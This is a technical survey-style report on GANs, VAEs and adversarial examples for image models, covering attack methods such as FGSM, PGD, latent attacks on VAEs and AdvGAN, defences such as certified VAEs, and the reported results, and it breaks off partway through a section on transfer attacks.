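# Generative adversarial networks and variational autoencoders in computer vision security

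## What GANs, VAEs and adversarial examples are

Generative adversarial networks (GANs) and variational autoencoders (VAEs) are neural networks that learn from a collection of images how to produce new images of the same kind. VAEs were introduced in 2013 and GANs in 2014. In those years researchers also found that image classifiers, the networks that assign a label such as "bus" or "7" to a picture, fail on pictures that someone has deliberately altered very slightly. Computer vision security deals with such failures and how to prevent them. How serious a failure is depends on what the classifier is used for. In *Beyond Vulnerabilities*, a survey of attacks on vision systems, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025) give the examples of reading traffic signs in driverless cars, analyzing medical scans and moderating pictures on social media.

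### Variational autoencoders

An autoencoder consists of an encoder, which maps an image to a short list of numbers called the latent code, and a decoder, which maps the code back to an image. Latent space is the space of all such codes. Training an ordinary autoencoder doesn't constrain how codes are arranged in this space, so a code picked at random may well decode to nonsense. *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013) addressed this by making both the encoder and the decoder output probability distributions.

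They suppose that every image x arises in two steps. Chance draws a code z from a fixed distribution p(z), normally a standard Gaussian (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in each coordinate). An image then comes from the distribution p(x|z), which the decoder computes. The best decoder would be the one that makes the training images most probable, but this requires p(x), a total over every code that could have produced x, and for a neural decoder that integral is out of reach. The encoder therefore supplies q(z|x), an approximation to the distribution of codes behind x, and training maximises a quantity that can never exceed log p(x):

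log p(x) ≥ E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

The right-hand side is the evidence lower bound, where "evidence" is the statistical term for p(x). Its first part, the reconstruction term, is an average over codes drawn from q(z|x) and is high when the decoder recovers the original image from those codes. The second part is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. For a Gaussian encoder with mean μ and standard deviation σ, it equals ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − log σ²) per coordinate, so the penalty is 0 for a coordinate with μ = 0 and σ = 1, and 2 for one with μ = 2 and σ = 1. This penalty pulls the codes of all the training images towards the same region around zero, so a new draw from p(z) tends to decode to a plausible image.

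VAEs are trained by backpropagation, which computes how the loss changes with each weight but can't differentiate through a random draw of z from q(z|x). Kingma and Welling solve this with the reparameterisation trick, which writes z = μ + σε, where ε is drawn from a standard Gaussian. All the randomness then comes from ε, which does not depend on the weights, and z varies smoothly with μ and σ. Their training loop takes 100 images, draws one ε for each, computes the gradient of the bound, updates the encoder and decoder together, and repeats. The resulting model is differentiable from end to end, which helps attackers as well as the people training it.

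### Generative adversarial networks

A GAN has no reconstruction term. In 2014 Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, paired a generator G, which turns a random latent code into an image, with a discriminator D, which takes an image and outputs the probability that it is real. They compared the pair to counterfeiters and police. The two networks have opposite goals on one formula:

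min over G, max over D: E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

The first average is over real images x and the second is over random codes z. Training adjusts D's weights to raise the value, so that D gives real images a high probability and generated ones a low probability. It adjusts G's weights to lower the value. For a fixed generator, the best possible discriminator outputs p(x) / (p(x) + g(x)), where p is the density of real images and g is the density of generated ones. Substituting this into the formula gives −log 4 plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence between p and g, a symmetric relative of the KL divergence. This divergence is zero only when p and g are equal, in which case the best discriminator outputs one half for every image.

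In practice, training alternates between the two networks. Goodfellow and colleagues updated the discriminator once on a batch of real and generated images, then updated the generator once. The generator's original loss, log(1 − D(G(z))), is almost flat early in training, when the discriminator rejects generated images with near certainty. They therefore trained the generator to maximise log D(G(z)) instead, which has the same equilibrium and much stronger gradients at that stage.

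Their convergence proof applies to distributions that can take any shape, and they noted that it does not extend to networks with a finite set of weights. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) still classes alternating gradients as a practical method without the classical guarantees. A familiar failure is mode collapse, in which the generator maps many different codes to the same few images. *Wasserstein GAN* (Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou, 2017) made training steadier by replacing the discriminator with a "critic" that estimates the earth-mover distance, the least work needed to reshape one distribution into the other. Training is steadier because this distance gives a usable gradient even when real and generated images do not overlap.

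VAEs have a different weakness in that they often produce blurry images. The survey *Generative AI in Depth* (Yazdani, Singh and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to losses that compare images pixel by pixel. Diffusion models, which produce an image by removing noise in many small steps, have since overtaken both GANs and VAEs.

### From an image back to its code

For security, the important difference between VAEs and GANs is what each can do with a given image. A VAE's encoder computes the image's code in one forward pass, and a defender can use the evidence lower bound to score how probable the image is under the model. Because the score is only a lower bound, a low value can mean either that the image is improbable or that the encoder fits it poorly. A plain GAN has neither an encoder nor an explicit density. *Adversarial Feature Learning* (Donahue, Darrell and Krähenbühl, 2016) added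 the missing encoder to GAN training, but with an ordinary pre-trained generator, finding the code of a given image requires a search.

Creswell and Bharath (2016) describe the search in *Inverting The Generator Of A Generative Adversarial Network*. It starts with a random z, generates G(z), measures its pixel-by-pixel difference from the target image, and moves z a little in the direction that reduces the difference, repeating until the difference stops shrinking. On MNIST, a standard set of small handwritten digits, the reconstructions kept both the digit and the handwriting style, with a mean error of about 0.03 to 0.04 per pixel. According to *Deep Compressed Sensing* (2019), the search usually takes hundreds or thousands of gradient steps, with several restarts. It also has no unique answer, since several values of z may give the same image. *Invert and Defend* (2019) points out that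 a generator that is not one-to-one has no exact inverse for a second network to learn.

Most images have no exact code, because a generator can output only a small fraction of all possible images. The set of images it can output is called its range. In *Compressed Sensing using Generative Models*, Bora, Jalal and colleagues (2017) tried to recover a picture from a small number of random measurements by searching for the code whose image fits those measurements. They used a VAE with 20-number codes for MNIST images of 784 pixels, and a GAN with 100-number codes for colour photographs of faces with 12,288 pixel values. Their theorem shows that, with high probability, the error is at most six times the distance from the true picture to the nearest image in the range, plus terms for noise and for an imperfect search. Better searching cannot reduce the first term, because the search can only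 return images in the range.

A defender may hope that an attacker's changes fall into that lost part. But the generator's range can include more than legitimate images. Creswell and Bharath trained a generator on characters from 30 writing systems, then searched for codes that would reproduce characters from 20 others. The reconstructions of most of these unfamiliar characters were sharp.

### Adversarial examples

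An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has made so that a model gets it wrong but people still recognise what it shows. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They looked for the smallest change r to an image x that would make a classifier assign a chosen wrong label to x + r, with all pixel values staying between 0 and 1. Because this is hard to solve exactly, they used L-BFGS, a standard optimiser, to minimise a weighted sum of the size of r and the classifier's loss on the wrong label, and adjusted the weight to find the smallest change that worked. Using this method, they made AlexNet, the leading photograph classifier of the time, label a series of unrelated pictures "ostrich", with an average distortion of 0.0065.

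Random noise lowers a classifier's accuracy far less than adversarial changes do. On MNIST, noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but a classifier still got 51% of them right. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero.

Security claims must state a perturbation budget, which limits how much an attacker can change an image, and the norm that measures the change. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which is the straight-line distance between the two images. If an attacker shifts each of 784 pixels by 0.1, the L-infinity norm is 0.1 and the L2 norm is 0.1 × √784 = 2.8. If the attacker instead turns one pixel from black (0) to white (1), both norms are 1, so the first change is smaller under L-infinity but larger under L2.

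### Why small changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained the effect with a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. Suppose an image has 784 pixels, the weights have an average absolute value of 0.1, and an attacker can change each pixel by at most 0.1. To reduce the score, the attacker lowers every pixel that has a positive weight and raises every pixel that has a negative one. Each change reduces the score by 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 on average, so the total reduction is 784 × 0.01 = 7.84. If the classifier converts scores to probabilities with the logistic function, a score of 3 falls to −4.84, and confidence in the class drops from about 95% to under 1%.

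If the attacker had picked the signs at random, the contributions would mostly have cancelled out. With every weight at a magnitude of exactly 0.1, the typical shift would be about 0.28, one twenty-eighth of the aligned shift. The aligned shift also grows with the number of pixel values, even when the budget per value stays the same. With 12,288 values, it would be about 123.

A deep network is not linear, but the attack needs only its gradient at one point. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels and moves each pixel by the full budget ε in the direction that raises the loss:

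x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ loss)

With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues raised the error of a maxout network, a strong classifier of the period, to 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. They took this as evidence that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions. Later work has cast doubt on that explanation. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, a 2019 paper that maps exactly where a network's output is linear along a line between two inputs, found that an image and its FGSM counterpart lie in different linear regions, and that the FGSM direction crosses more of these regions than a random direction does. The arithmetic of the 784 pixels holds for linear models but explains at most part of the vulnerability of deep networks.

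### Stronger attacks and adversarial training

FGSM takes a single large step, which is a crude way to increase the loss when the loss surface is curved. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, its error rate stays at around 63% to 69% for budgets from 2 to 32, according to the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018). Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps instead. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) started the attack at a random point within the budget. They then repeatedly took a small step along the sign of the gradient, moving the result back to the nearest allowed image whenever it left the budget. They restarted the attack 100,000 times on single images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. From this they conjectured that no other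 attack relying on gradients alone would do much better.

Adversarial training uses such attacks to produce the training data. Mądry and colleagues wrote the goal as

min over weights: E[max over allowed changes δ of loss(x + δ, y)]

where y is the correct label. For each batch, PGD approximates the inner maximum, and an ordinary training step then lowers the loss on the altered images. Goodfellow and colleagues had already tried a cheaper version with FGSM images making up half the loss, and cut their maxout network's error under FGSM from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size left it at 86.2%. But Mądry and colleagues found that at large budgets a network can overfit to FGSM's narrow set of images and have no resistance to PGD whatever.

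Their own MNIST network kept 89.3% accuracy under the strongest PGD attack they ran, with a budget of 0.3 per pixel. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with a budget of 8 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale, the outcome depended heavily on the attack:

| Attack on the CIFAR-10 network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| FGSM, using the network's own gradients | 56.1% |
| PGD with 20 steps, using the network's own gradients | 45.8% |
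| PGD with 7 steps, built on an independently trained copy | 64.2% |
| PGD with 7 steps, built on a copy trained only on unaltered images | 86.0% |

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly under attack. It depends on the model, the attack and the attack's budget. The attack success rate is the share of adversarial examples that the model misclassifies.

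The table also separates attackers by what they know. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the model and its defence, including gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker has only the model's outputs, or not even those. An attacker without access to the outputs can still use a transfer attack, which builds adversarial examples on a surrogate model and uses them on the victim. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues found that a network misclassified 20.3% of the adversarial examples built on a small MNIST network of a different size, while larger random noise caused no errors. Knowing the defence matters as much as knowing the weights. An attack designed around a particular defence is called an adaptive attack, and a defence tested only against ready-made attacks has not been tested thoroughly.

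### Two meanings of "adversarial"

"Adversarial" has different meanings in the two literatures. In "generative adversarial network" it describes two networks trained with opposed losses. No attacker is involved, and the finished generator is an ordinary image generator. In "adversarial example" it refers to an attacker. The overlap confused readers early enough that *Generative Adversarial Nets* has a paragraph separating the two. Ian Goodfellow co-wrote that paper and both of the early papers on adversarial examples, which adds to the confusion. "Adversarial training" is even more confusing because some papers, including *Adversarial Out-domain Examples for Generative Models* (2019), use it to mean training a GAN. In this report it always means training a classifier on adversarial examples.

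Generative models play three roles in work on adversarial examples. Attackers train them to output perturbations directly, or search their latent space for images that a classifier gets wrong. Defenders use them to replace a suspicious input with a nearby image that the generator can produce, or to supply extra training data. Generative models are also targets, because a VAE's encoder is a neural network that takes an image as input, and an attacker can perturb that image as they would for a classifier.

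## Attacks on variational autoencoders, from 2016

A classifier outputs one label, so its attacker only has to change that label. A VAE outputs a whole image, and its attacker may want a particular wrong one, such as a 0 where the input plainly shows a 7. Tabacof, Tavares and Valle (2016), in *Adversarial Images for Variational Autoencoders*, first tried the obvious method, which is to adjust the input until the output resembles the target image. This only blurred the reconstruction. They then aimed at the latent code instead. The decoder sees nothing but the code, so an input that has the target's code will come out as the target. For an original image x and a target image t, they searched for the distortion d that minimises

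KL(q(z|x + d) ‖ q(z|t)) + C‖d‖

while keeping every pixel in its valid range. The constant C sets how heavily the search penalises distortion.

They attacked 25 pairs of images from MNIST and 25 from SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, with 100 values of C for each pair. Distortions of the size that fools classifiers barely changed the reconstructions, and a close match to the target required heavy distortion. Between these extremes, similarity to the target rose nearly linearly with distortion. Ordinary autoencoders, which have no randomness, were only slightly easier to attack. Classifiers showed the same linear relation in their raw scores. Converting those scores to probabilities hides it, because a small change in score near the boundary can flip the classifier's answer, while a VAE has no such boundary.

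### Three ways to attack

Kos, Fischer and Song (2017), in *Adversarial examples for generative models*, worked on the same problem at about the same time and described why someone might attack a VAE. In their example, two people share a VAE to save bandwidth. The sender encodes a picture and transmits only the code, which the receiver decodes. An attacker who has a copy of the VAE puts a doctored picture of a kitten on a web page. The sender likes the picture and sends it, but the receiver sees a request to pay money into the attacker's bank account. The attacker never touches the transmission. The same attack could work on a surveillance system that stores compressed video for later analysis.

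Their main target was a VAE-GAN, a VAE trained with an added discriminator, which gives sharper reconstructions. They compared three attacks:

- The classifier attack trains a new classifier on the latent codes, then uses a standard method to find an input that this classifier gets wrong.
- The loss attack uses the VAE's own training loss, but compares the output with the target's reconstruction instead of the input.
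- The latent attack minimises the distance between the input's code and a target code.

With f(x\*) for the code of the altered image x\* and z_t for the target code, the latent attack solves

minimise over x\*: λ‖x − x\*‖₂ + ‖z_t − f(x\*)‖₂

where λ plays the part of C above. The target code can come from one image or be an average, such as the mean code of all the zeros in the training set.

| Attack | Mean L2 change, MNIST | Mean L2 change, SVHN | Seconds per 1,000 MNIST images |
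|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 3.36 | 1.77 | 277 |
| Loss | 3.68 | 2.36 | 734 |
| Latent | 2.96 | 2.80 | 236 |

The loss attack is slow because it has to run the decoder at every step. The classifier attack cut the added classifier's accuracy on MNIST from 98% to between 0% and 2%, but many of the reconstructions were not the intended digit. To measure this, Kos and colleagues encoded each reconstruction again and classified the new code. By this measure, the classifier attack succeeded on 29% to 90% of images when the target was 0, depending on the starting digit, and on none when the target was 4. The added classifier assigns high confidence even to codes unlike any in training, which the decoder can't turn into plausible images.

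The latent attack, aimed at the mean code for 0, succeeded on at least 96% of images for every starting digit. Other targets were harder. For 9, the success rate ranged from 28% to 97% depending on the starting digit. On SVHN, about 85 of 100 reconstructions from the latent attack were convincing zeros, compared with about 5 of 100 from the loss attack. On CelebA, a celebrity face dataset, both attacks worked, and the loss attack gave slightly better results with less distortion. Attacking the output can therefore work, although it failed for Tabacof and colleagues.

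These attacks make visible changes to the image. An L2 change of 2.96 on MNIST is about 0.105 per pixel (root mean square), compared with the 0.06 that reduced Szegedy's classifiers to zero accuracy. Kos and colleagues also tried an untargeted attack, which moves the code as far as possible from its original position. It usually failed because the distance can grow without limit, so the search never settles on a reasonable image. A fixed limit on the size of the perturbation removes that problem, and *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) uses the attack with such a limit against detectors that rely on an autoencoder.

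### Which change moves the code most

A linear encoder with two pixels and a two-number code is enough to show what the search exploits. Suppose

z₁ = 2(x₁ − x₂) and z₂ = ½(x₁ + x₂)

If the attacker raises both pixels by 0.1, z₁ does not change and z₂ rises by 0.1. Raising the first pixel by 0.1 and lowering the second by 0.1 instead raises z₁ by 0.4 and leaves z₂ unchanged. Both changes have the same L2 norm, 0.14, but the second moves the code four times as far, and no other change of that size moves it further. Its direction corresponds to the largest singular value of the encoder's matrix.

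The size of the pixel change also depends on where the target lies. Reaching a target code 0.4 away along z₁ requires changing each pixel by 0.1, compared with 0.4 for a target the same distance away along z₂. A real encoder is not linear, but near any image its Jacobian, the table of derivatives of each code coordinate with respect to each pixel, takes the place of the matrix. An attack then needs a decoder that turns the shift in code into a visibly different picture.

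### Measuring success without a label

Success rates like those of Kos and colleagues require class labels, and they miss outputs that have the right class but look nothing like the target. Gondim-Ribeiro, Tabacof and Valle (2018) proposed a measure that needs no labels in *Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders*. They run the attack with 51 values of C and plot the distortion of the input against the distance from the output to the target. On the horizontal axis, 0 is no distortion and 1 is the full distance between the original and the target. On the vertical axis, 1 is the output before any attack and 0 is the model's own reconstruction of the target. The measure is the area under this curve, and a larger area means a more resistant model. If the curve falls in a straight line and reaches the target at half the full distortion, the area is 0.25.

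A plain VAE scored 0.25 for resistance to latent attacks, averaged over MNIST, SVHN and CelebA. DRAW, a VAE that builds an image in steps and attends to one patch at a time, scored 0.95 with 16 steps. When the researchers attacked the output instead of the latent code, DRAW's score fell to 0.47. Without its attention mechanism, DRAW fell from 0.75 to 0.26, no better than the plain VAE's 0.27 under the same output attack. Most of DRAW's apparent protection was therefore specific to latent attacks. No attack in the study both reproduced the target well and kept the distortion invisible.

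Weak optimisation can also make a model look more robust than it is. *Revealing Hidden Vulnerabilities in Autoencoders through Gradient Signal Restoration* (2025) strengthens attacks by restoring gradients that shrink as they pass back through the network.

### Disentangled and hierarchical VAEs

The first defences changed how the VAE learns. Willetts, Camuto and colleagues (2019) argued in *Improving VAEs' Robustness to Adversarial Attack* that an encoder with almost no noise can make a VAE act like a lookup table, in which neighbouring codes can decode to unrelated pictures. If the encoder adds more noise, the codes of similar images overlap, and training has to make neighbouring codes decode to similar pictures.

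To get this overlap, they borrowed a penalty from work on disentanglement, which tries to make each code coordinate stand for one feature, such as hair colour. The penalty is on total correlation, the KL divergence between the distribution of all codes and the product of its coordinates' separate distributions, which is zero when the coordinates are independent. A VAE with this penalty, weighted by a factor β, is called a β-TCVAE. It resisted attack better than a plain VAE, but its reconstructions were blurrier. Disentanglement hardly improved, so it didn't account for the gain in robustness.

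To recover the lost detail, they applied the penalty to a hierarchical VAE, which has several layers of codes. A first version, whose decoder read only the bottom layer, brought no improvement, probably because an attacker could concentrate on that layer. In the final version, the Seatbelt-VAE, the decoder reads every layer. They adapted the attack to sum the mismatch with the target over all layers, and also tried attacks on the output. At the highest β, the attacker's final loss on pictures of chairs and faces was about ten million times higher than without the penalty, but the negative log-likelihood of the target image, which is closer to what a viewer would notice, only doubled.

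They also trained classifiers on the codes and attacked the VAE that produced them. On SVHN, accuracy under attack was 15% with a plain VAE, 46% with a β-TCVAE and 57% with a Seatbelt-VAE. On CIFAR-10, it was 16%, 26% and 39%. But on unattacked CIFAR-10 images, accuracy was lower with the Seatbelt-VAE (48%) than with the plain VAE (57%). In these tests the attacker copied the code of an image with a different label and did not use the classifier's gradients, so a stronger attack was possible.

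Making a VAE deeper does not by itself protect it from attacks. *Diagnosing Vulnerability of Variational Auto-Encoders to Adversarial Attacks* (2021) reports successful attacks on NVAE, a much deeper hierarchical VAE.

### Margins and certificates

None of this says how large a change a given VAE can withstand. Any change to the input alters the reconstruction a little, and the encoder's noise alters it even with no attack, so "the output stays the same" is useless as a definition. Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the Robustness of Variational Autoencoders*, call a VAE r-robust to a change if the new reconstruction is more likely than not to lie within distance r of the original one. The margin is the size of input change below which this always holds. For small changes they derived

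margin ≥ σ_min · Φ⁻¹(p) / ‖J‖

Here σ_min is the encoder's smallest standard deviation, and p is the probability that an unattacked reconstruction stays within r. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so 0.84 becomes about 1. The norm ‖J‖ measures the size of the encoder's Jacobian as the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

For the two-pixel encoder above, ‖J‖ = √(4 + 4 + ¼ + ¼) = 2.92. With a noise level of 0.1 and p = 0.84, the margin is at least 0.034. Doubling the noise doubles this lower bound if p stays the same, but too much noise spoils the reconstructions, and the bound is zero at p = 0.5.

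The formula also explains why a β-VAE, which multiplies the KL term of the training loss by β, is harder to attack. As β rises, the encoder becomes noisier and its Jacobian shrinks. Camuto and colleagues confirmed both effects on MNIST. They tested their models with a new white-box attack, the maximum damage attack, which has no target and pushes the reconstruction as far as it can from the original. Models with larger margins suffered less damage. Raising β again worsens reconstruction, and if β is too high, the VAE can't reconstruct even clean images. The bound isn't a strict guarantee, because it assumes that the encoder is linear near the image and that the attack doesn't change the noise level.

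Barrett, Camuto and colleagues (2021), in *Certifiably Robust Variational Autoencoders*, removed those two weaknesses. They limit the Lipschitz constant of the encoder and decoder, which is the most by which a network can stretch the distance between any two inputs. To enforce the limit, they make each layer's weight matrix preserve lengths at most, use an activation function that doesn't stretch distances either, and then scale each layer so that the whole network has the chosen constant. With constant b for the encoder, a for the decoder and a fixed noise vector of length s, one of their two bounds on the margin for every possible input is

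margin ≥ √((1 − m)(r/a)² − 4s²) / b

where m is the probability with which the reconstruction must stay within r. The owner can choose all these values before training.

Their MNIST experiments used r = 8 and m = 0.5. With s = 0.1 and both constants at 5, the formula gives a margin of 0.22, and with both at 10 it gives 0.05. This is a weak guarantee, because a distance of 8 spread evenly over 784 pixels is an easily visible change of 0.29 per pixel, and the latent attack of Kos and colleagues used changes more than ten times as large as 0.22. The bounds are also loose, since the margins measured under the maximum damage attack were larger than the certified ones. But a certificate holds against every attack within its margin, including adaptive ones. The useful constants were between about 5 and 10. Smaller constants harmed reconstruction too much, and larger ones left the VAE about as easy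 to attack as a standard one.

*Support is All You Need for Certified VAE Training* (2025) presents a different way to certify VAEs. Its method, CIVET, computes a bound on the VAE's worst error over a region of inputs and trains the network to lower that bound.

### Training the encoder on the decoder's output

*The Autoencoding Variational Autoencoder* (Cemgil, Ghaisas and colleagues, 2020) starts from the observation that when a VAE decodes a code and then encodes the resulting image, the new code may be far from the old one. Repeating the cycle makes an image drift, sometimes into a different digit. Ordinary training applies the encoder only to training images, so it does not constrain the encoder's behaviour on other images, even those the decoder produces.

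Their repair adds a second pass to training. The encoder maps a training image to a code z, the decoder turns z into a new image, and the encoder maps that image to a second code z′. An extra term in the loss penalises the distance between z and z′. Training doesn't use any attacks. After training, they froze the encoder, trained a linear classifier on its codes, and ran PGD through both together, a white-box attack on the complete system. The table gives digit-recognition accuracy on ColorMNIST, a coloured version of MNIST, with attack budgets measured in the L-infinity norm. The last row is their earlier method, which generates attacks during training.

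| Training | No attack | Budget 0.1 | Budget 0.2 | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary VAE | 93.8% | 5.8% | 0.0% | 1× |
| Self-consistent | 97.3% | 88.1% | 54.8% | 1.5× |
| With attacks of size 0.2 | 95.7% | 92.6% | 87.3% | 4× |

The results on CelebA were much more uneven. With a budget of 0.1, accuracy stayed at 91.5% for "has a moustache" but fell to 3.6% for "smiling" and 7.3% for "wearing lipstick". Moustaches are rare in CelebA, so a classifier that almost always predicts "no" scores well, and its output is hard to change. The protection nearly vanished for smiles and lipstick, which appear in roughly half the photographs.

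Reconstruction error on ColorMNIST barely rose, but the Fréchet inception distance, a standard measure of image quality where lower is better, worsened from 12.4 to 15.5. Cemgil and colleagues suspected that the more constrained encoder caused this drop in quality, and left open whether it is unavoidable. *Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding* (2025) reports that adversarial training improved both quality and robustness for the VAE inside an image generator.

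### Correcting the code at test time

Kuzina, Welling and Tomczak (2022), in *Alleviating Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders with MCMC*, found that earlier defenses did not carry over well from one dataset to another. Their method corrects the latent code after encoding, without changing the trained VAE. They hypothesized that an attack makes the encoder produce a code z under which the decoder assigns the image x low probability. The encoder only approximates the true distribution of codes for an image, which is proportional to p(x|z)p(z), and the defender can compute this product using the decoder.

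The defender therefore takes the encoder's code as a starting point and runs Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC). Each round gives the code a random momentum, moves it a few steps guided by the gradient of log p(x|z)p(z), and accepts or rejects the new position by a rule that makes the chain converge to the true distribution. The defender then passes the final code to the decoder or classifier.

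Their theorem bounds how far the corrected codes for the attacked image can be from the encoder's codes for the clean one. The bound has three terms. The first vanishes as the chain runs longer, the second is the encoder's ordinary approximation error, and the third, which accounts for the attack, shrinks faster than the square root of the perturbation's size. That rate holds only for very small perturbations, but attacks on VAEs tend to need fairly large ones.

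Kuzina and colleagues reported better robustness for β-VAEs, β-TCVAEs and NVAE on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, ColorMNIST and CelebA, with no loss on clean images. The correction step requires extra computation for every image. They assume the attacker knows the encoder and any classifier but has no access to the correction step, so the attack is not adaptive. An attacker who knew about the step could search for an image that the decoder reconstructs best from the wrong code, and the chain would then settle on that code.

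## Neural networks trained to produce adversarial perturbations, from 2017

PGD and the attacks on VAEs run a new search for every image. Even the fastest attack by Kos and colleagues took 236 seconds for 1,000 small images of digits. In 2017 researchers began to replace this search with a neural network trained to take an image and output an adversarial version of it. The attacker needs the classifier and its gradients only during training. Afterwards, one forward pass through the network produces an adversarial example. Researchers also call these networks generators, although their input is an image instead of a random code and most of them have no discriminator.

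### Adversarial transformation networks

Baluja and Fischer (2017), in *Adversarial Transformation Networks*, trained a network g to make a fixed classifier f output a chosen target class t. The training loss has two parts:

β · L2(g(x), x) + L2(f(g(x)), r(f(x), t))

The first part keeps the new image close to the original, and β sets its weight. The second part compares the classifier's output on the new image with an altered version of its output on the original. The function r produces the altered version by raising the target's probability to 1.5 times the highest probability, then rescaling all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. If the classifier gives an image 60% for "3", 30% for "8" and 10% for "7", and the target is "7", the altered output is 50% for "7", 33% for "3" and 17% for "8". Because the other classes keep their original order, the network has to change the image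 less. Training needs no labels, because both outputs come from the classifier.

On MNIST, Baluja and Fischer trained a separate network for each target digit. With β at 0.01, the most successful of their three designs produced the target label for 69.1% of images. Lowering β to 0.001 raised this to 95.9%, but the digits were less faithful to the originals. The loss sets no hard limit on how much an image can change, so these rates aren't tied to a stated perturbation budget.

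The attacks also transferred badly. Networks that succeeded on 82.5% of images against the classifier they were trained against succeeded on 7.7% to 28.9% against four others. The rate was 15.7% against one that had the same architecture and differed only in its initial weights. Training against three classifiers at once raised success on the two left out of training from 15.7% to 34.7% and from 28.9% to 64.1%.

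### Perturbations with a fixed budget

Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues (2017), in *Generative Adversarial Perturbations*, added the missing limit on the perturbation's size. Their method, GAP, multiplies the generator's output by min(1, ε/‖output‖), which keeps its norm within the budget ε, and adds the result to the image. In one version, the generator receives an image and produces a perturbation for it. In the other, it receives a fixed pattern of random noise and produces a single universal perturbation, which the attacker adds to every image.

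They measured the fooling rate, the share of images whose predicted label changes. The table lists this rate for ImageNet classifiers with an L-infinity perturbation budget of 10 on the 0-to-255 scale.

| Perturbation | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | Inception |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pattern for all images | 83.7% | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| A separate one for each image | 80.8% | 84.1% | 98.3% |

On VGG-16, the generator that takes the image as input did worse than the universal pattern. It could have matched the universal pattern by outputting that pattern for every image, so training had not found the best generator. With a chosen target class, the universal pattern succeeded on 52.0% of images, averaged over ten classes, and the per-image version succeeded on 89.1%.

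The approach also worked on semantic segmentation, where a network labels every pixel. On street scenes from the Cityscapes dataset, one universal pattern made a segmentation network's output match the attacker's chosen label map on 92.1% of pixels.

Poursaeed and colleagues report 0.28 milliseconds per image for classification, compared with several minutes for the strongest search-based attack of the period. For street scenes they report 133 to 336 milliseconds. The street scenes have only about six times as many pixels, so the shorter classification time probably comes from processing many images at once.

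### AdvGAN

Poursaeed and colleagues had also tried adding a discriminator, and found that it made the attack worse. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks*, found the opposite. In their system, AdvGAN, a generator G maps an image x to a perturbation G(x), and a discriminator D learns to tell x + G(x) from unaltered images. The generator minimises

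L_adv + α · L_GAN + β · L_hinge

where α and β are weights.

L_adv trains the generator to make the classifier give the wrong answer. Xiao and colleagues used the highest score among the other classes minus the target class's score, set to zero once the target class scores highest. Without this term, the generator could minimize the remaining loss by outputting all zeros, since an unchanged image gives the discriminator no perturbation to detect and makes L_hinge zero.

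L_GAN is the usual GAN objective with x + G(x) as the generated image, and it pushes the altered images to look like real ones. Removing it lowered the attack success rate on MNIST from 98.3% to 91.1% at the same budget of 0.3 per pixel. This is surprising, since one would expect requiring realism to reduce the success rate. The researchers suggest that images closer to real ones may fool classifiers better, but the experiment doesn't test this explanation.

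L_hinge is E[max(0, ‖G(x)‖₂ − c)], which is zero while the L2 norm is below a chosen bound c and grows above it. Without this term, only the discriminator would limit the perturbation's size, and Xiao and colleagues say it also stabilizes GAN training. When they tried a plain penalty on the L2 norm with no discriminator, the success rate fell to 86.2%. A plain penalty keeps shrinking the perturbation even when its norm is well below c.

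In a test of whether the results looked natural, the attack altered 100 ImageNet-type photographs with a budget of 0.01 (pixel values run from 0 to 1) and fooled Inception-v3 every time. Online workers then saw each original beside its altered copy for two seconds. They picked the altered copy as more realistic in 49.4% of 500 choices, about what guessing would give.

For black-box attacks, AdvGAN first needs a local copy of the victim model. The simpler method, static distillation, trains a network to imitate the victim's outputs on ordinary images and then attacks this copy. But the copy may differ from the victim on adversarial images, because it was not trained on any. Dynamic distillation alternates between training the generator against the current copy and retraining the copy on the victim's outputs for the new adversarial images. On CIFAR-10, it raised the success rate over static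 distillation from 10.3% to 78.5% against one victim and from 13.3% to 81.8% against another. It requires access to the victim's outputs throughout training.

AdvGAN's best-known result comes from a public challenge in which Mądry's group invited attacks on an adversarially trained MNIST network. AdvGAN took first place among the black-box entries with "92.76% accuracy". That figure is the network's accuracy under attack, not the attack's success rate, so AdvGAN fooled the network on at most 7.24% of the digits. With full access to the network, AdvGAN lowered accuracy to 88.93%, while the PGD attack in the same comparison lowered it to 93.66%. However, Mądry and colleagues' strongest PGD attack had lowered accuracy to 89.3% on a network of this kind, so AdvGAN's advantage over a thorough search was tiny.

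### Training on paintings and X-rays

Dynamic distillation requires querying the target model. An attacker who cannot do so depends on transfer, which was also weak in GAP. A universal perturbation made for ResNet-152 fooled VGG-16 on only 31.9% of images.
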